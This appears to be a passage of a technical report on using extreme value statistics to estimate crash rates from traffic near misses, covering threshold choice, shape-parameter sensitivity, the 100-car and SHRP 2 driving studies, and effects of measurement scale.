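Two plots help the analyst choose a threshold. The first shows the average excess against the threshold u. Above a valid threshold, the average excess is σ_u/(1 − ξ), which is linear in u, so the analyst looks for the point where the plot becomes straight. The second shows the fitted parameters for a range of thresholds, which should stay steady above a valid threshold once the scale is adjusted for the change in u. In one of their simulations, Liu and colleagues chose −1.1 seconds because both conditions held from about there. Reading the plots takes judgment, so two analysts may choose different thresholds.

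A generalized Pareto fit gives the crash probability per exceedance, R, so the expected number of crashes is R multiplied by the number of exceedances, n_u. The formulas that Liu and colleagues print omit n_u when converting R to an annual count, which would be correct only if R were the expected number of crashes in the whole observation period. Farah and Azevedo include the factor when they apply their fitted probability of 1.79% to a second simulator experiment with 166 near misses. They get 166 × 0.0179 ≈ 3 expected collisions, but nine occurred.

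With block maxima, R is the probability of a crash per block, so the annual crash count is R times the number of blocks in a year. A year of Indiana daylight contains about 17,650 quarter-hour blocks, so one daytime crash a year corresponds to an R of about 0.00006. That value is far out in the tail of the curve, which Songchitruksa and Tarko fitted to eight hours of video per intersection.

### How the shape parameter determines the estimate

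Suppose a camera films an intersection for 400 hours and records 40 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The threshold is u = −1.5, and the fitted scale is σ = 0.4. At this pace the intersection has 876 exceedances a year. The probability that an exceedance is a crash is

R = (1 + 3.75ξ)^(−1/ξ),

because 1.5/0.4 = 3.75. Only the shape is still missing.

| Shape ξ | Where the fitted tail ends | Chance that an exceedance is a crash | Crashes per year |
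|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 2.4% | 21 |
| −0.1 | 2.5 s past contact | 0.9% | 8 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 s past contact | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| −0.3 | 0.17 s before contact | 0 | 0 |

For ξ = −0.2, for example, the bracket is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. For ξ = −0.3, the tail ends at −1.5 + 0.4/0.3 ≈ −0.17, which is a TTC of 0.17 seconds. Under this fit, no encounter can have a shorter TTC, so the estimated crash rate is exactly zero, however many near misses there are.

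The fitted curve's end point reaches contact, a negated TTC of zero, when ξ = −0.267. A slightly higher ξ gives a tiny crash rate, and any lower ξ gives a rate of zero. Negated TTCs above zero have no physical meaning, but the method counts all the probability that the curve places there as crashes.

These four curves are hard to tell apart in the data. The median TTC among the near misses would be 1.22 seconds for ξ = 0 and 1.25 seconds for ξ = −0.3. The curves differ mainly among the few closest encounters, so the estimate depends heavily on those few and on how accurately the software measured them.

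If the generalized Pareto distribution is correct, the choice of threshold should not affect the crash estimate. With ξ = −0.2, raising the threshold from −1.5 to −1.0 changes the scale from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. About 24% (0.75⁵) of the original exceedances pass the new threshold, and each of these is a crash with probability 0.41%, or (1/3)⁵. Multiplying the two gives the probability that an original exceedance is a crash, which is again 0.1%. With real data the distribution is only approximately correct, so the estimate can change with the threshold.

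### Why very negative shapes are unreliable

Maximum likelihood breaks down when the shape is below −1. The generalized Pareto density is

h(y) = (1/σ)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1).

For shapes between −1 and 0, the density falls to zero at the end point. At −1 it is flat, so all excesses up to the end point are equally likely. Below −1 it rises toward the end point and becomes infinite there. A fitting program can then increase the likelihood without limit by moving the end point closer to the largest observation. No best fit exists, and the fitted tail ends almost exactly at the worst near miss in the sample. If that near miss had a TTC of 0.4 seconds, the fit would rule out any smaller TTC only because none had been observed yet.

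Songchitruksa and Tarko summarize the limits on maximum likelihood estimation that Richard Smith derived in 1985. When ξ is above −0.5, maximum likelihood has its usual properties. When ξ is between −1 and −0.5, it gives an estimate, but the usual formulas for standard errors do not apply. When ξ is below −1, it is unlikely to give an estimate.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated traffic with the Wiedemann model, a set of hand-written driving rules, in its default settings. They got fitted shapes below −1 at four of the five intersections and treated those fits as invalid. After they pooled five simulated hours, the lowest shape was −2.76. With the fitted scale of 1.26 and a threshold of −0.8, that tail ends at a TTC of 0.34 seconds. The fits probably failed because the smallest TTCs in this traffic formed several clumps instead of a smooth curve.

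An estimate of zero crashes can be wrong even when the fitted shape is above −1. At the Indiana intersection where it rained, the fitted shape was −0.45 and the estimate was zero crashes in four years, but the records contain seven.

### How uncertain the estimates are

The standard error of the fitted shape ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances and a shape above −0.5. In the worked example, 40 exceedances and a fitted shape of −0.2 give a standard error of 0.13, so the 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.45 to 0.05. With the scale held at 0.4, the probability that an exceedance is a crash ranges over that interval from zero to 3.2%. This corresponds to between zero and 28 crashes a year, with a central estimate of 0.9 a year. Allowing for error in the scale as well gives a similar upper limit.

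Songchitruksa and Tarko report similarly wide intervals for real intersections. One intersection had six recorded daytime right-angle crashes in four years. Their estimate from 58 extreme PETs was 6.5, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 169, so the close agreement was largely luck.

Some published intervals are too narrow. Farah and Azevedo give a 95% interval of 1.77% to 1.82% for their collision probability. Its width matches the random error expected from the million simulated draws they used, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Their shape parameter of −0.236 has a standard error of 0.05. Moving it up or down by one standard error, with the other parameters fixed, changes the probability to 0.9% or 2.9%. This check is rough because errors in the parameters partly offset each other, but it shows that even 463 near misses leave far more uncertainty than the published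 interval reflects.

The estimate improves slowly with more data. In the worked example with a shape of −0.2, estimating the crash probability to within a factor of two with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 exceedances, or four years of filming at one exceedance every ten hours. Counting crashes instead would take about 8,000 exceedances, or nine years, for the same precision, so extrapolation would save a little over half the time, provided the fitted form is correct.

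The saving is larger where near misses are more plentiful compared with crashes. The example has about 1,000 exceedances per crash, whereas the two intersections that Songchitruksa and Tarko simulated had, for every crash, more than 35,000 PETs below six seconds. They concluded that observing for 30 to 50 days, eight hours a day, would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts. They drew the simulated PETs from a generalized Pareto distribution adjusted to match the recorded crashes. The test therefore measures random error and the effect of block length, but it cannot show whether real crashes follow such a distribution.

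### Non-stationary, Bayesian and multivariate versions

Non-stationary models drop the assumption of a stable process by letting the parameters depend on conditions. Songchitruksa and Tarko made the location parameter depend on the number of PETs below 4.5 seconds in each quarter-hour:

μ_t = β₀ + β₁ × (number of short PETs in block t).

At the study's busiest crash site, β₁ was 0.30, so each additional short PET moved the distribution of the quarter-hour's most extreme PET 0.3 seconds closer to contact. Each block then has its own crash probability, and the expected number of crashes is the sum of these probabilities. This matters because a few dangerous periods can contribute most of the crashes, and a single average distribution would obscure them. The link function, which connects a condition to a parameter, is often linear, as here, but *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction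 at intersections* (2025) introduces a non-linear one for pedestrian crashes in mixed traffic.

Bayesian models combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data were seen. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each site its own parameters but estimates them jointly, so data from other sites inform the estimates for a site with few near misses. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, uses one distribution for ordinary conflicts and a generalized Pareto distribution for extreme ones, and estimates the threshold between them as part of the model instead of reading it from a plot. Of five versions tested on conflicts from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, the one with a lognormal distribution for ordinary conflicts fitted best and estimated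 crashes most accurately.

When there are few extremes, the result can depend strongly on the prior. In the worked example, a prior that excluded shapes below −0.267 would guarantee a crash rate above zero before any data were collected. Such a prior can be reasonable, since crashes do happen at most intersections, but the estimate then relies on that knowledge as well as on the near misses.

Multivariate models use two or more measures of closeness. For a car following another, an analyst might combine TTC with the braking rate needed to avoid a collision, since either can show a danger that the other understates. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) develops a model with two measures for overtaking, where a driver can hit either the oncoming car or the car being passed. Such a model has to estimate how often both measures are extreme in the same encounter. This estimate has the fewest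 observations behind it, because those encounters are rarer than extremes of either measure alone.

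## When a near miss can stand in for a crash

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes is sound only if both come from the same process and differ only in how close the road users came to each other.

Researchers often defend using near misses with the weaker claim that places or drivers with many near misses also have many crashes. Traffic volume alone can make this true, because a busy intersection has more of both. This correlation helps a city decide which intersection to rebuild first, but it does not justify extending a curve to zero. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the two claims with the example of a workplace where machines injure hands and objects fall from the roof. Hand injuries are more common than deaths from falling objects, but safer machines would not prevent those deaths.

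The problem is as old as the method. As Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Campbell, Joksch and Green fitted extreme value distributions to three measures of car-following in 1996, and all three fits gave crashes a probability of zero. Campbell and his co-authors warned that the method works only if crashes and ordinary driving come from the same distribution. Davis and his co-authors restate the warning as a mixture:

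P(crash) = P(crash | normal driving) · P(normal driving) + P(crash | close call) · P(close call).

A sample of normal driving can determine only the first product. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the unusual 1% of trips accounted for 99.9% of a safe agent's failures but barely changed the overall curve.

### An initiating condition and an evasive action

Davis and colleagues describe each event with two variables. The initiating condition, u, covers the speeds, the gap, the driver's reaction time and what the other road user does. The evasive action, x, is what the driver does to avoid a collision, such as braking at 6 m/s². Together, u and x determine whether a crash happens. Davis and colleagues assume that in a given situation a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided.

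Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the leader brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², which takes 40 m. The follower has 70 m to stop. A driver who starts braking after one second has used up 20 m and needs to brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the driver waits two seconds, the minimum rises to 6.7 m/s². If the driver waits three seconds, it rises to 20 m/s², about twice what tires can deliver, so braking can't prevent the crash.

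Let Uⱼ be the set of initiating conditions in which xⱼ is the weakest action that prevents a crash. Then

P(crash) = Σ P(Uⱼ) · P(x < xⱼ | Uⱼ),

where the sum also includes the conditions in which no action is enough and a crash is certain. The crash probability is thus a mixture over initiating conditions. A mild condition can contribute many crashes if drivers often fail to respond to it, and a dangerous one can contribute few if they nearly always respond well.

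To bring in near misses, Davis and colleagues define a close encounter as an event without a crash in which the next weaker evasive action would have led to one. For crashes that some action could have prevented,

P(crash) = Σ P(close encounter at level j) · [ P(x < xⱼ | Uⱼ) / P(x = xⱼ | Uⱼ) ].

The fraction in brackets is the number of crashes per close encounter, and each level of severity has its own.

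### Drivers who brake late and drivers who never look up

According to Davis and colleagues, an analyst who wants to estimate crashes from near misses must test each event counterfactually, by working out whether a weaker evasive action would have led to a crash, and must also find out how drivers choose their evasive actions at each level of severity. The formula also works only if drivers in each situation sometimes brake just hard enough to avoid a crash. If they never do, the denominator is zero and there are no close encounters from which to estimate the crashes.

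Drivers who brake late meet this requirement. Some brake too weakly and crash, while others in the same situation brake just hard enough. Drivers who never look up do not brake, so they crash without producing any near misses. The table gives made-up numbers for 10,000 conflicts in which the follower had to brake hard.

| Following driver | Conflicts | Brakes just hard enough | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
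| Brakes late | 9,990 | 999 | 10 |
| Never looks up | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An analyst who knows that late brakers have one crash per 100 close encounters would estimate about 10 crashes from the 999 close encounters, when the true number is 20. If the number of drivers who never look up doubles from 10 to 20, crashes rise to 30, but close encounters fall to 998.

A TTC threshold is a little more inclusive because it does not require an evasive action. A roadside camera would record a driver who never looked up if the vehicle ahead sped away in time. Such cases would be a small part of the sample, though, and their TTCs probably follow a different curve from those of attentive drivers. Attentive drivers brake harder as contact approaches, which makes very small TTCs rare, but a driver looking at a phone does not react to the closing gap.

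Davis and colleagues also tried a shortcut on five pairs of cars on Interstate 94 in Minnesota. In each pair, the follower had stopped in time, usually by braking only slightly harder than necessary. They estimated the weakest braking that would have avoided a crash, then the chance that a driver in a surprise-braking test would have braked less hard. One follower had needed 5.2 m/s², which gave a 13.8% chance of a crash. The other four pairs added almost nothing, so the expected total for all five was 0.142 crashes.

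The shortcut assumes that drivers' braking follows the same distribution in every dangerous situation. That distribution must give practically no weight to drivers who do not brake, because a pair that needed braking of 3.9 m/s² got a crash probability of zero.

Experiments cast doubt on the first assumption too. In *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), an oncoming car in a simulator swerved into the driver's lane along one of three paths. Drivers reliably took a way out when one was fairly certain, but they hesitated and typically crashed when the other car's path was hard to predict. Steering also conflicts with the idea that a stronger action is always safer. In an earlier simulator study that Johnson and colleagues describe, everyone who swerved to one side avoided the oncoming car, while those who swerved to the other typically hit it.

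### The 100-car study

The 100-car study recorded crashes and near-crashes with the same equipment, which allows a direct test of the premise. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) fitted 100 cars in and around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and accelerometers in 2003 and 2004 and followed about 240 drivers for roughly a year. Software flagged moments of hard braking, hard swerving or short TTC. Analysts reviewed more than 110,000 flagged moments and, as Guo and colleagues report, found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes.

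The study defined a crash as any contact, at any speed, that measurably transferred kinetic energy. It defined a near-crash as any situation that required a rapid evasive maneuver, close to the limits of the vehicle, to avoid a crash. As a guide, that meant braking harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) or steering hard enough to produce a sideways acceleration above 0.4 g.

Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, tested whether the near-crashes could predict the number of crashes in which the equipped car ran into the car ahead. There were 384 near-crashes of this type, but only 29 had radar signals good enough to find the smallest TTC. The team multiplied these 29 values by −1 and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, with location μ = −1.21, scale σ = 0.21 and shape ξ = −0.096. The probability that an event reaches contact is then

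R = 1 − exp{ −[1 − 0.096 × 1.21/0.21]^(1/0.096) }.

The term in square brackets is 0.447, and raising it to the power 10.4 gives 0.00023. R has the same value to two digits. Multiplying R by the 398 events, near-crashes and crashes together, gives 0.09 expected crashes. Jonasson and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.09. The cars had 14 such crashes, more than 150 times the estimate.

The interval is almost certainly too narrow. With 29 observations, the standard error of the shape parameter is roughly 0.12. With the other two parameters unchanged, a shape of 0 would give an estimate of 1.3 crashes, and any shape below −0.174 would give zero. But predicting 14 crashes would require a shape of about 0.3, more than three standard errors above the fitted value, so random error in the shape is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

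### Slow crashes and fast near-crashes

Jonasson and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the speeds. Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all 29 usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. The curve therefore described a different kind of event from most of the crashes.

The study's definitions make this mismatch more likely. A driver approaching a stationary car at speed v must brake at a rate of at least v/(2 · TTC) to stop in time. At 20 m/s, the required braking reaches 0.5 g when the TTC is 2 seconds. At 2 m/s, it doesn't reach 0.5 g until the TTC is 0.2 seconds and the bumpers are 40 cm apart. A driver in a traffic jam can therefore come very close to the next car without it counting as a near-crash, but even the lightest measurable bump counts as a crash.

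Missing radar data may have added to the mismatch. The 29 usable events are less than 8% of the near-crashes, and the other 355 may include slow ones.

The test therefore doesn't establish whether near-crashes at higher speeds predict crashes at those speeds, since only two crashes are relevant. The expected count would be two if the shape parameter were about 0.03, which is only about one standard error above the fitted value, so the method could be roughly right or badly wrong for faster traffic.

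Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, report a "severe discrepancy" between the crashes and the near-crashes. They conclude that the crashes, not the near-crashes, have little relevance for improving safety. Severity data from Guo and colleagues give this some support. Of 15 crashes into a leading vehicle, one involved an injury or an airbag, three more led to police reports of damage, and six were low-force contacts. But if a developer's failure rate includes every contact, even minor bumps, an estimate based on the near-crashes would have missed nearly all of those bumps.

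The crashes and near-crashes differed in evasive action as well as speed. Of the 14 drivers in Guo and colleagues' comparison who ran into the car ahead, nine made no evasive maneuver, while all 377 drivers in the corresponding near-crashes made one. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive maneuver. Guo and his co-authors argue that the difference does not matter for their purpose of identifying risk factors such as drowsiness. But it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because the nine drivers resemble the ones who never look up.

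It is unclear how common such crashes are elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues cite two studies of real crashes, one in which 32% of drivers took evasive action and one in which all of them did. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from data quality. They also cite an analysis of rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a later, larger study, in which drivers took evasive action in the great majority of events.

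Jonasson and colleagues also checked whether possible causes became more extreme as near-crashes came closer to contact. Maximum speed and the time spent looking away within a three-second window did not depend on TTC, and only the length of the off-road glance that overlapped with the start of the danger did. The evidence is thin, since only 25 events had usable video, but it suggests that the timing of a glance matters more than the total time spent looking away.

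### Evidence in favor of near-crashes

Guo and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion using data from the same cars. They found no contributing factor that appeared in crashes but never in near-crashes. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. Crash and near-crash counts rose together almost linearly across age groups, lighting conditions and types of weather.

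Most of this supports the weaker claim. People do most of their driving in clear weather, so the counts of crashes and near-crashes would both be highest then even if their causes were unrelated. The number of crashes per near-crash also varied significantly with traffic density, road curvature and road surface condition, so no single ratio would convert one count into the other. When Guo and his co-authors estimated how much a factor raised the risk, pooling near-crashes with crashes always gave a lower estimate than using crashes alone. They regard the pooled estimate as a conservative lower bound, which is useful for identifying dangerous habits but does not give a crash rate.

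Wu and Jovanis, in *Crashes and crash-surrogate events*, let the ratio of crashes to near-crashes depend on the circumstances of each event. Using data on 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes, they predicted crash frequencies that matched the observed ones reasonably well. Their varying ratio is closer to the model of Davis and his co-authors, in which each level of severity has its own ratio. But the method needs crash data to estimate the ratio, so it cannot replace that data.

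Definitions can change the ratio of near-crashes to crashes as much as behavior does. The 100-car study had 11 near-crashes per crash. For SHRP 2, a similar but much larger American study, *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes from 5.5 million trips, or fewer than two near-crashes per crash. A likely reason is that VTTI now counts a tire touching a curb as a crash, as McClafferty and Walker explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024).

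Near-crashes and crashes also differ in which drivers have them. In VTTI's *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study*, drivers' scores for breaking traffic rules and seeking thrills correlated at about 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Part of the gap may be noise, because most drivers have no crash during a study.

The most recent assessment also comes from Virginia Tech. McClafferty and Walker had developed a scale that rates near-crashes at four levels of severity based on relative speed, TTC and the type of conflict, with some room for judgment. In the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), analysts rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand and compared them with crashes and normal driving. The study concludes that near-crashes are a practical substitute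 for crashes in models of high- and moderate-severity events, but leaves extreme crashes to future research.

Rating near-crashes by severity addresses one problem in the 100-car comparison, because analysts no longer have to mix mild events with serious ones. But SHRP 2 still requires a near-crash to involve a rapid evasive maneuver, so the sample excludes drivers who failed to react and avoided a crash by luck. A substitute would be most valuable for extreme crashes, which are too rare to count.

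### Estimating how often evasive action fails

If near-crashes leave out failed reactions, an analyst needs another way to find out how often reactions fail. Yamada and Kuroki (2019), in *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model*, approach this by asking what would have happened to each driver with and without an evasive action. They divide drivers in an event into four types:

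- "Safe" drivers avoid a crash either way.
- "Normal" drivers avoid a crash only if they act.
- "Doomed" drivers crash either way.
- "Incompetent" drivers crash only if they act, for example by swerving into another car.

Their measure is the probability that a normal driver does act and so avoids the crash. One minus this probability is the crash-to-conflict ratio for normal drivers. Nobody can observe a driver's type directly, because each driver either acts or does not. Yamada and Kuroki therefore derive bounds and apply them to events from the 100-car study in which a driver was following another vehicle:

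| Following driver | Crash | Near-crash | Less serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive action | 7 | 0 | 29 |
| Evasive action | 8 | 380 | 5,754 |

The driver acted and did not crash in 6,134 events, and failed to act and crashed in seven. The lower bound on the probability that a driver acts is 6,134/(6,134 + 7) = 0.9989, which would mean that normal drivers fail to act at most once in about 900 events.

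The bound assumes that there are at least as many doomed drivers as safe ones, which the table makes doubtful. Every doomed driver crashes, so at most 15 drivers were doomed. But 29 drivers did nothing and did not crash, and each of them was safe unless acting would have caused a crash. The assumption holds only if at least 14 of the 29 were of this second, incompetent type, which is hard to believe of drivers who mostly needed only to brake.

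Without that assumption, the failure rate could be much higher. If most of the 5,754 minor incidents would have ended harmlessly anyway, and only the 380 near-crashes depended on the driver's action, the probability of acting falls to 380/387, or 98.2%. Normal drivers would then fail to act about 16 times as often as the bound allows. The small standard errors also understate the uncertainty in the data, because Yamada and Kuroki count seven of 15 crashing drivers as not reacting, while Guo and colleagues count nine of 14. With either count, the estimate of how often drivers fail to act comes from the crashes.

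A near-crash can still supply the initiating condition for a simulated crash. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) adds near-crashes to its crash data if the leading car moved much as one did in a real crash, on the grounds that a slower or weaker reaction by the follower would have caused a crash. It then reweights the combined data to preserve the original distribution of crashes.

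Analysts have to estimate the follower's response from other data, such as recordings of where drivers look. Jonasson and colleagues used 19,616 six-second clips from the 100-car study to estimate that glances away from the road last 1.1 seconds on average, assuming their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, about 6% of glances would last longer than 3 seconds, enough to make the crash in the earlier braking example unavoidable if the glance began just as the leader braked. The exponential distribution may not fit these dangerous long glances, so the team proposes fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to them separately. Analysts would then extrapolate the length of a glance, which they can measure without waiting for a near miss, instead of the gap between two cars.

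## How estimates depend on the chosen measure and compare with recorded crashes

Two analysts studying the same encounters can get crash rates that differ by a factor of ten or more if they measure closeness differently, put the same measure on a different scale, or start the extrapolation from a different threshold. Their estimates can be compared with crash records, but most sites have too few crashes to show which estimate is right.

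### One intersection, two measures

Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, used two days of video from a Minsk intersection with traffic lights to analyze 792 encounters in which a car turned left in front of an oncoming one. Only 194 of these had a time-to-collision (TTC), because many of the turning drivers had stopped to wait and were not on a collision course. The team therefore also used T2, the time until the second vehicle reaches the point where the two paths cross. T2 equals TTC on a collision course, but it is also defined when the vehicles would just miss each other, so the team could calculate it for all 792 encounters.

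The intersection had five recorded crashes of this kind in 11 years, or about one every 800 days. Borsos and colleagues estimated the same quantity from the smallest TTC or T2 of each encounter:

| Method | Measure and threshold | Near misses | Fitted shape ξ | Estimated days per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks over threshold | TTC below 4 s | 48 | −0.20 | 245 |
| Peaks over threshold | T2 below 2 s | 130 | −0.25 | 28 |
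| Block maxima | TTC below 3.5 s | 31 | 1.10 | 0.9 |
| Block maxima | TTC below 4 s | 48 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| Block maxima | TTC below 5 s | 100 | 0.09 | 4.9 |
| Block maxima | T2 below 2 s | 130 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Block maxima | T2 below 3.5 s | 443 | −0.13 | 2.7 |

With peaks over threshold, changing from TTC to T2 makes the estimated crash frequency about nine times as high. Borsos and colleagues consider TTC more accurate because its estimate was closer to the crash record, but less precise because it used fewer observations. However, random error alone could explain the difference. The fitted shape parameter for TTC has a standard error of 0.12. Raising it by one standard error, and lowering the scale as a new fit would, gives an estimate of roughly one crash every 19 days, while lowering it by one standard error gives an estimate of no crashes.

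The choice of method had an even larger effect. The same 48 encounters with a TTC below 4 seconds gave one crash every 245 days with peaks over threshold and one every three days with block maxima. For block maxima, the team treated each encounter as a block and then kept only the dangerous ones, so the data stop abruptly at the threshold. A generalized extreme value curve with a positive shape also starts abruptly, but has a long tail toward contact. In the fit to TTCs below 3.5 seconds, the curve starts at 3.545 seconds, almost exactly at the cutoff. The high crash estimates are therefore probably a side effect of how the team selected the data.

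Borsos and colleagues conclude that the two measures are transferable if the threshold for T2 is stricter than the one for TTC. A T2 threshold of 2.5 seconds, for example, gave about the same crash probability per near miss as a TTC threshold of 5 seconds. But 232 encounters met the T2 threshold and only 100 met the TTC threshold, so the estimated crash rates still differed by a factor of 2.5.

### Measuring the braking a driver needs

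A car that hits another reaches a TTC of zero only at contact, but the crash is often certain earlier, once the brakes can no longer stop the car in time. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes a measure of closeness to that point. The brake threat number (BTN) is the braking a driver needs divided by the braking the car can deliver. With a leader at constant speed,

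BTN = v² / (2 · d · a_max),

where v is the closing speed, d the gap and a_max the strongest available braking. Above a BTN of 1, braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

TTC and BTN can rank the same events differently. Suppose a_max is 8 m/s². A car closing at 2 m/s from 2 m away has a TTC of 1 second and a BTN of 0.13, so light braking is enough. A car closing at 15 m/s from 15 m away also has a TTC of 1 second, but its BTN is 0.94 and the driver has almost no time left to act.

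In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) compared a measure of how close a vehicle is to a collision, such as TTC, with a measure of how close it is to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, such as BTN. They used data from a large field test with human drivers and considered only rear-end collisions. The choice of measure significantly affected the conclusions, and the second measure gave more credible collision rates.

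A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a driver brakes at a constant rate a and matches the leader's speed with a gap m to spare. While the closing speed is v, the gap is m + v²/2a, so the TTC is m/v + v/2a. This is smallest when v = √(2am), which gives

TTC_min = √(2m/a).

A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² and ends up 1 m from the car ahead reaches a minimum TTC of 0.5 seconds, while one who ends up 25 cm away reaches 0.25 seconds. If all final gaps under a meter are about equally common, a TTC below 0.25 seconds is only a quarter as common as one below 0.5. The tail of the negated TTC then has a shape parameter of −0.5 and ends exactly at contact. An analyst would therefore estimate zero crashes even from unlimited crash-free data, although drivers who brake slightly later do hit the car ahead. BTN avoids this problem because it peaks when braking starts and is slightly above 1 for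 a driver who starts slightly too late. Real braking is less regular, so the effect should be weaker in real data.

Åsljung also tested several measures in subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, and all of them gave failure rates fairly close to the true one. Subset simulation uses a measure only to rank simulated runs by how close they came to failure, so measures that produce the same ranking give the same result. Extrapolation also uses the distances between the values.

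### Transformations that keep the order but change the tail

Analysts can give the most dangerous encounters the largest values by negating TTC or by taking 1/TTC or e^(−TTC). All three transformations rank the encounters in the same order but space their values differently.

The effect is easiest to see with a shortcut for estimating the shape. In a generalized Pareto distribution, half of the excesses are larger than y₁ = σ(2^ξ − 1)/ξ and a quarter are larger than y₂ = σ(4^ξ − 1)/ξ. Dividing y₂ by y₁ gives 2^ξ + 1, so

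2^ξ = (y₂ − y₁) / y₁.

The earlier example had 40 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 400 hours, or 876 a year. If 20 of them have a TTC below 1.25 seconds and 10 have a TTC below 1.03 seconds, then with negated TTC, y₁ is 0.25 and y₂ is 0.47, so 2^ξ = 0.22/0.25 = 0.88 and ξ = −0.18. The same steps on the other scales give the following results.

| Scale | Values at 1.5, 1.25 and 1.03 s | Value at contact | Shape ξ | Crashes per year |
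|---|---|---|---|---|
| −TTC | −1.5, −1.25, −1.03 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.9 |
| e^(−TTC) | 0.223, 0.287, 0.357 | 1 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 1/TTC | 0.667, 0.800, 0.971 | Infinity | 0.36 | 0 |

The exponential scale gives 3.6 times as many crashes as negation. The inverse scale gives none, because TTC is zero at a crash, which makes 1/TTC infinite, and a tail with a finite scale parameter gives infinity zero probability. An analyst who uses 1/TTC therefore has to count any TTC below some small positive cutoff as a crash. In this example, a cutoff of 0.1 seconds gives 0.18 crashes a year, and a cutoff of 0.05 seconds gives 0.03.

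The same difficulty arises outside traffic. *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) fitted weekly maxima of wave height in the North Sea and estimated that the height exceeded once in a hundred years is 14.66 m. Engineers may be more interested in the drag force on an offshore platform, which is proportional to the square of the height. Fitting the squared heights and converting the result back gave an estimate of 16.27 m. The fitted shape parameter changed from −0.12, which implies a maximum possible wave height, to 0.11, which implies no maximum.

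Wadsworth and colleagues derive the size of this shift. If an analyst raises the data to the power λ, the shape changes by approximately

(a/b) · (λ − 1),

where b is the typical size of a block maximum and a is its spread. In the limit of endless data, a power transformation leaves a negative or zero shape unchanged. With real samples it does not, and more data removes the discrepancy only slowly. Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate λ along with the other parameters, so that the final interval includes the uncertainty about the scale. Their method requires positive values that grow as the danger grows, which rules out negated TTC.

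Chen, Johnsson and D'Agostino (2025), in *The effect of data transformation on the severe event prediction*, worked out how a set of common linear and non-linear transformations changes the tail, then tested the effect on crash predictions with Swedish traffic data. They compared the predictions with estimates from an accident model built on local data with an empirical Bayes correction, rather than with raw crash counts. Such a correction typically combines the number of crashes expected at a site of that type with the number recorded there, so one unusual year has less influence. The resulting benchmark is steadier than a small number of recorded crashes, although its accuracy depends on the accident model. Chen and colleagues suggest that analyzing the effect of transformations could become a standard step in crash prediction.

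An analyst who tries several transformations and keeps the one that best matches the crash record has used that record to choose the model, so a fair test requires crashes from other sites.

### How far the threshold moves the answer

Analysts usually choose the threshold using the mean residual life plot, which shows the average excess over each threshold, and the stability plot, which shows the fitted parameters at each threshold. Both are hardest to read at high thresholds, where the few remaining observations make the curves erratic.

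In Minsk, the plots suggested thresholds of 4 seconds for TTC and 2 seconds for T2. Few drivers would call an encounter with a TTC of 4 seconds a near miss, but lowering the threshold to 3 seconds would have left only 15 observations. Borsos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a good fit and a threshold that makes sense for safety.

A goodness-of-fit test helps little with the choice. Borsos and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Every fit passed, including the one that predicted a crash every 0.9 days. With 31 observations, the standard version of the test rejects a fit only if the gap exceeds about 0.24. That fit predicted a crash probability of 0.07 per near miss, and an error of that size in the tail is too small for the test to detect.

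Some analysts instead use a fixed share of the data. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that used the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12%. A fixed share makes the choice repeatable, but the right share depends on the site and the sample, and these studies had no common basis for choosing theirs.

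The hybrid model that Yue and colleagues tested treats the threshold u as one of its parameters and describes all conflicts with one distribution function,

F(x) = B(x) for x below u,
F(x) = B(u) + [1 − B(u)] · H(x − u) for x at or above u,

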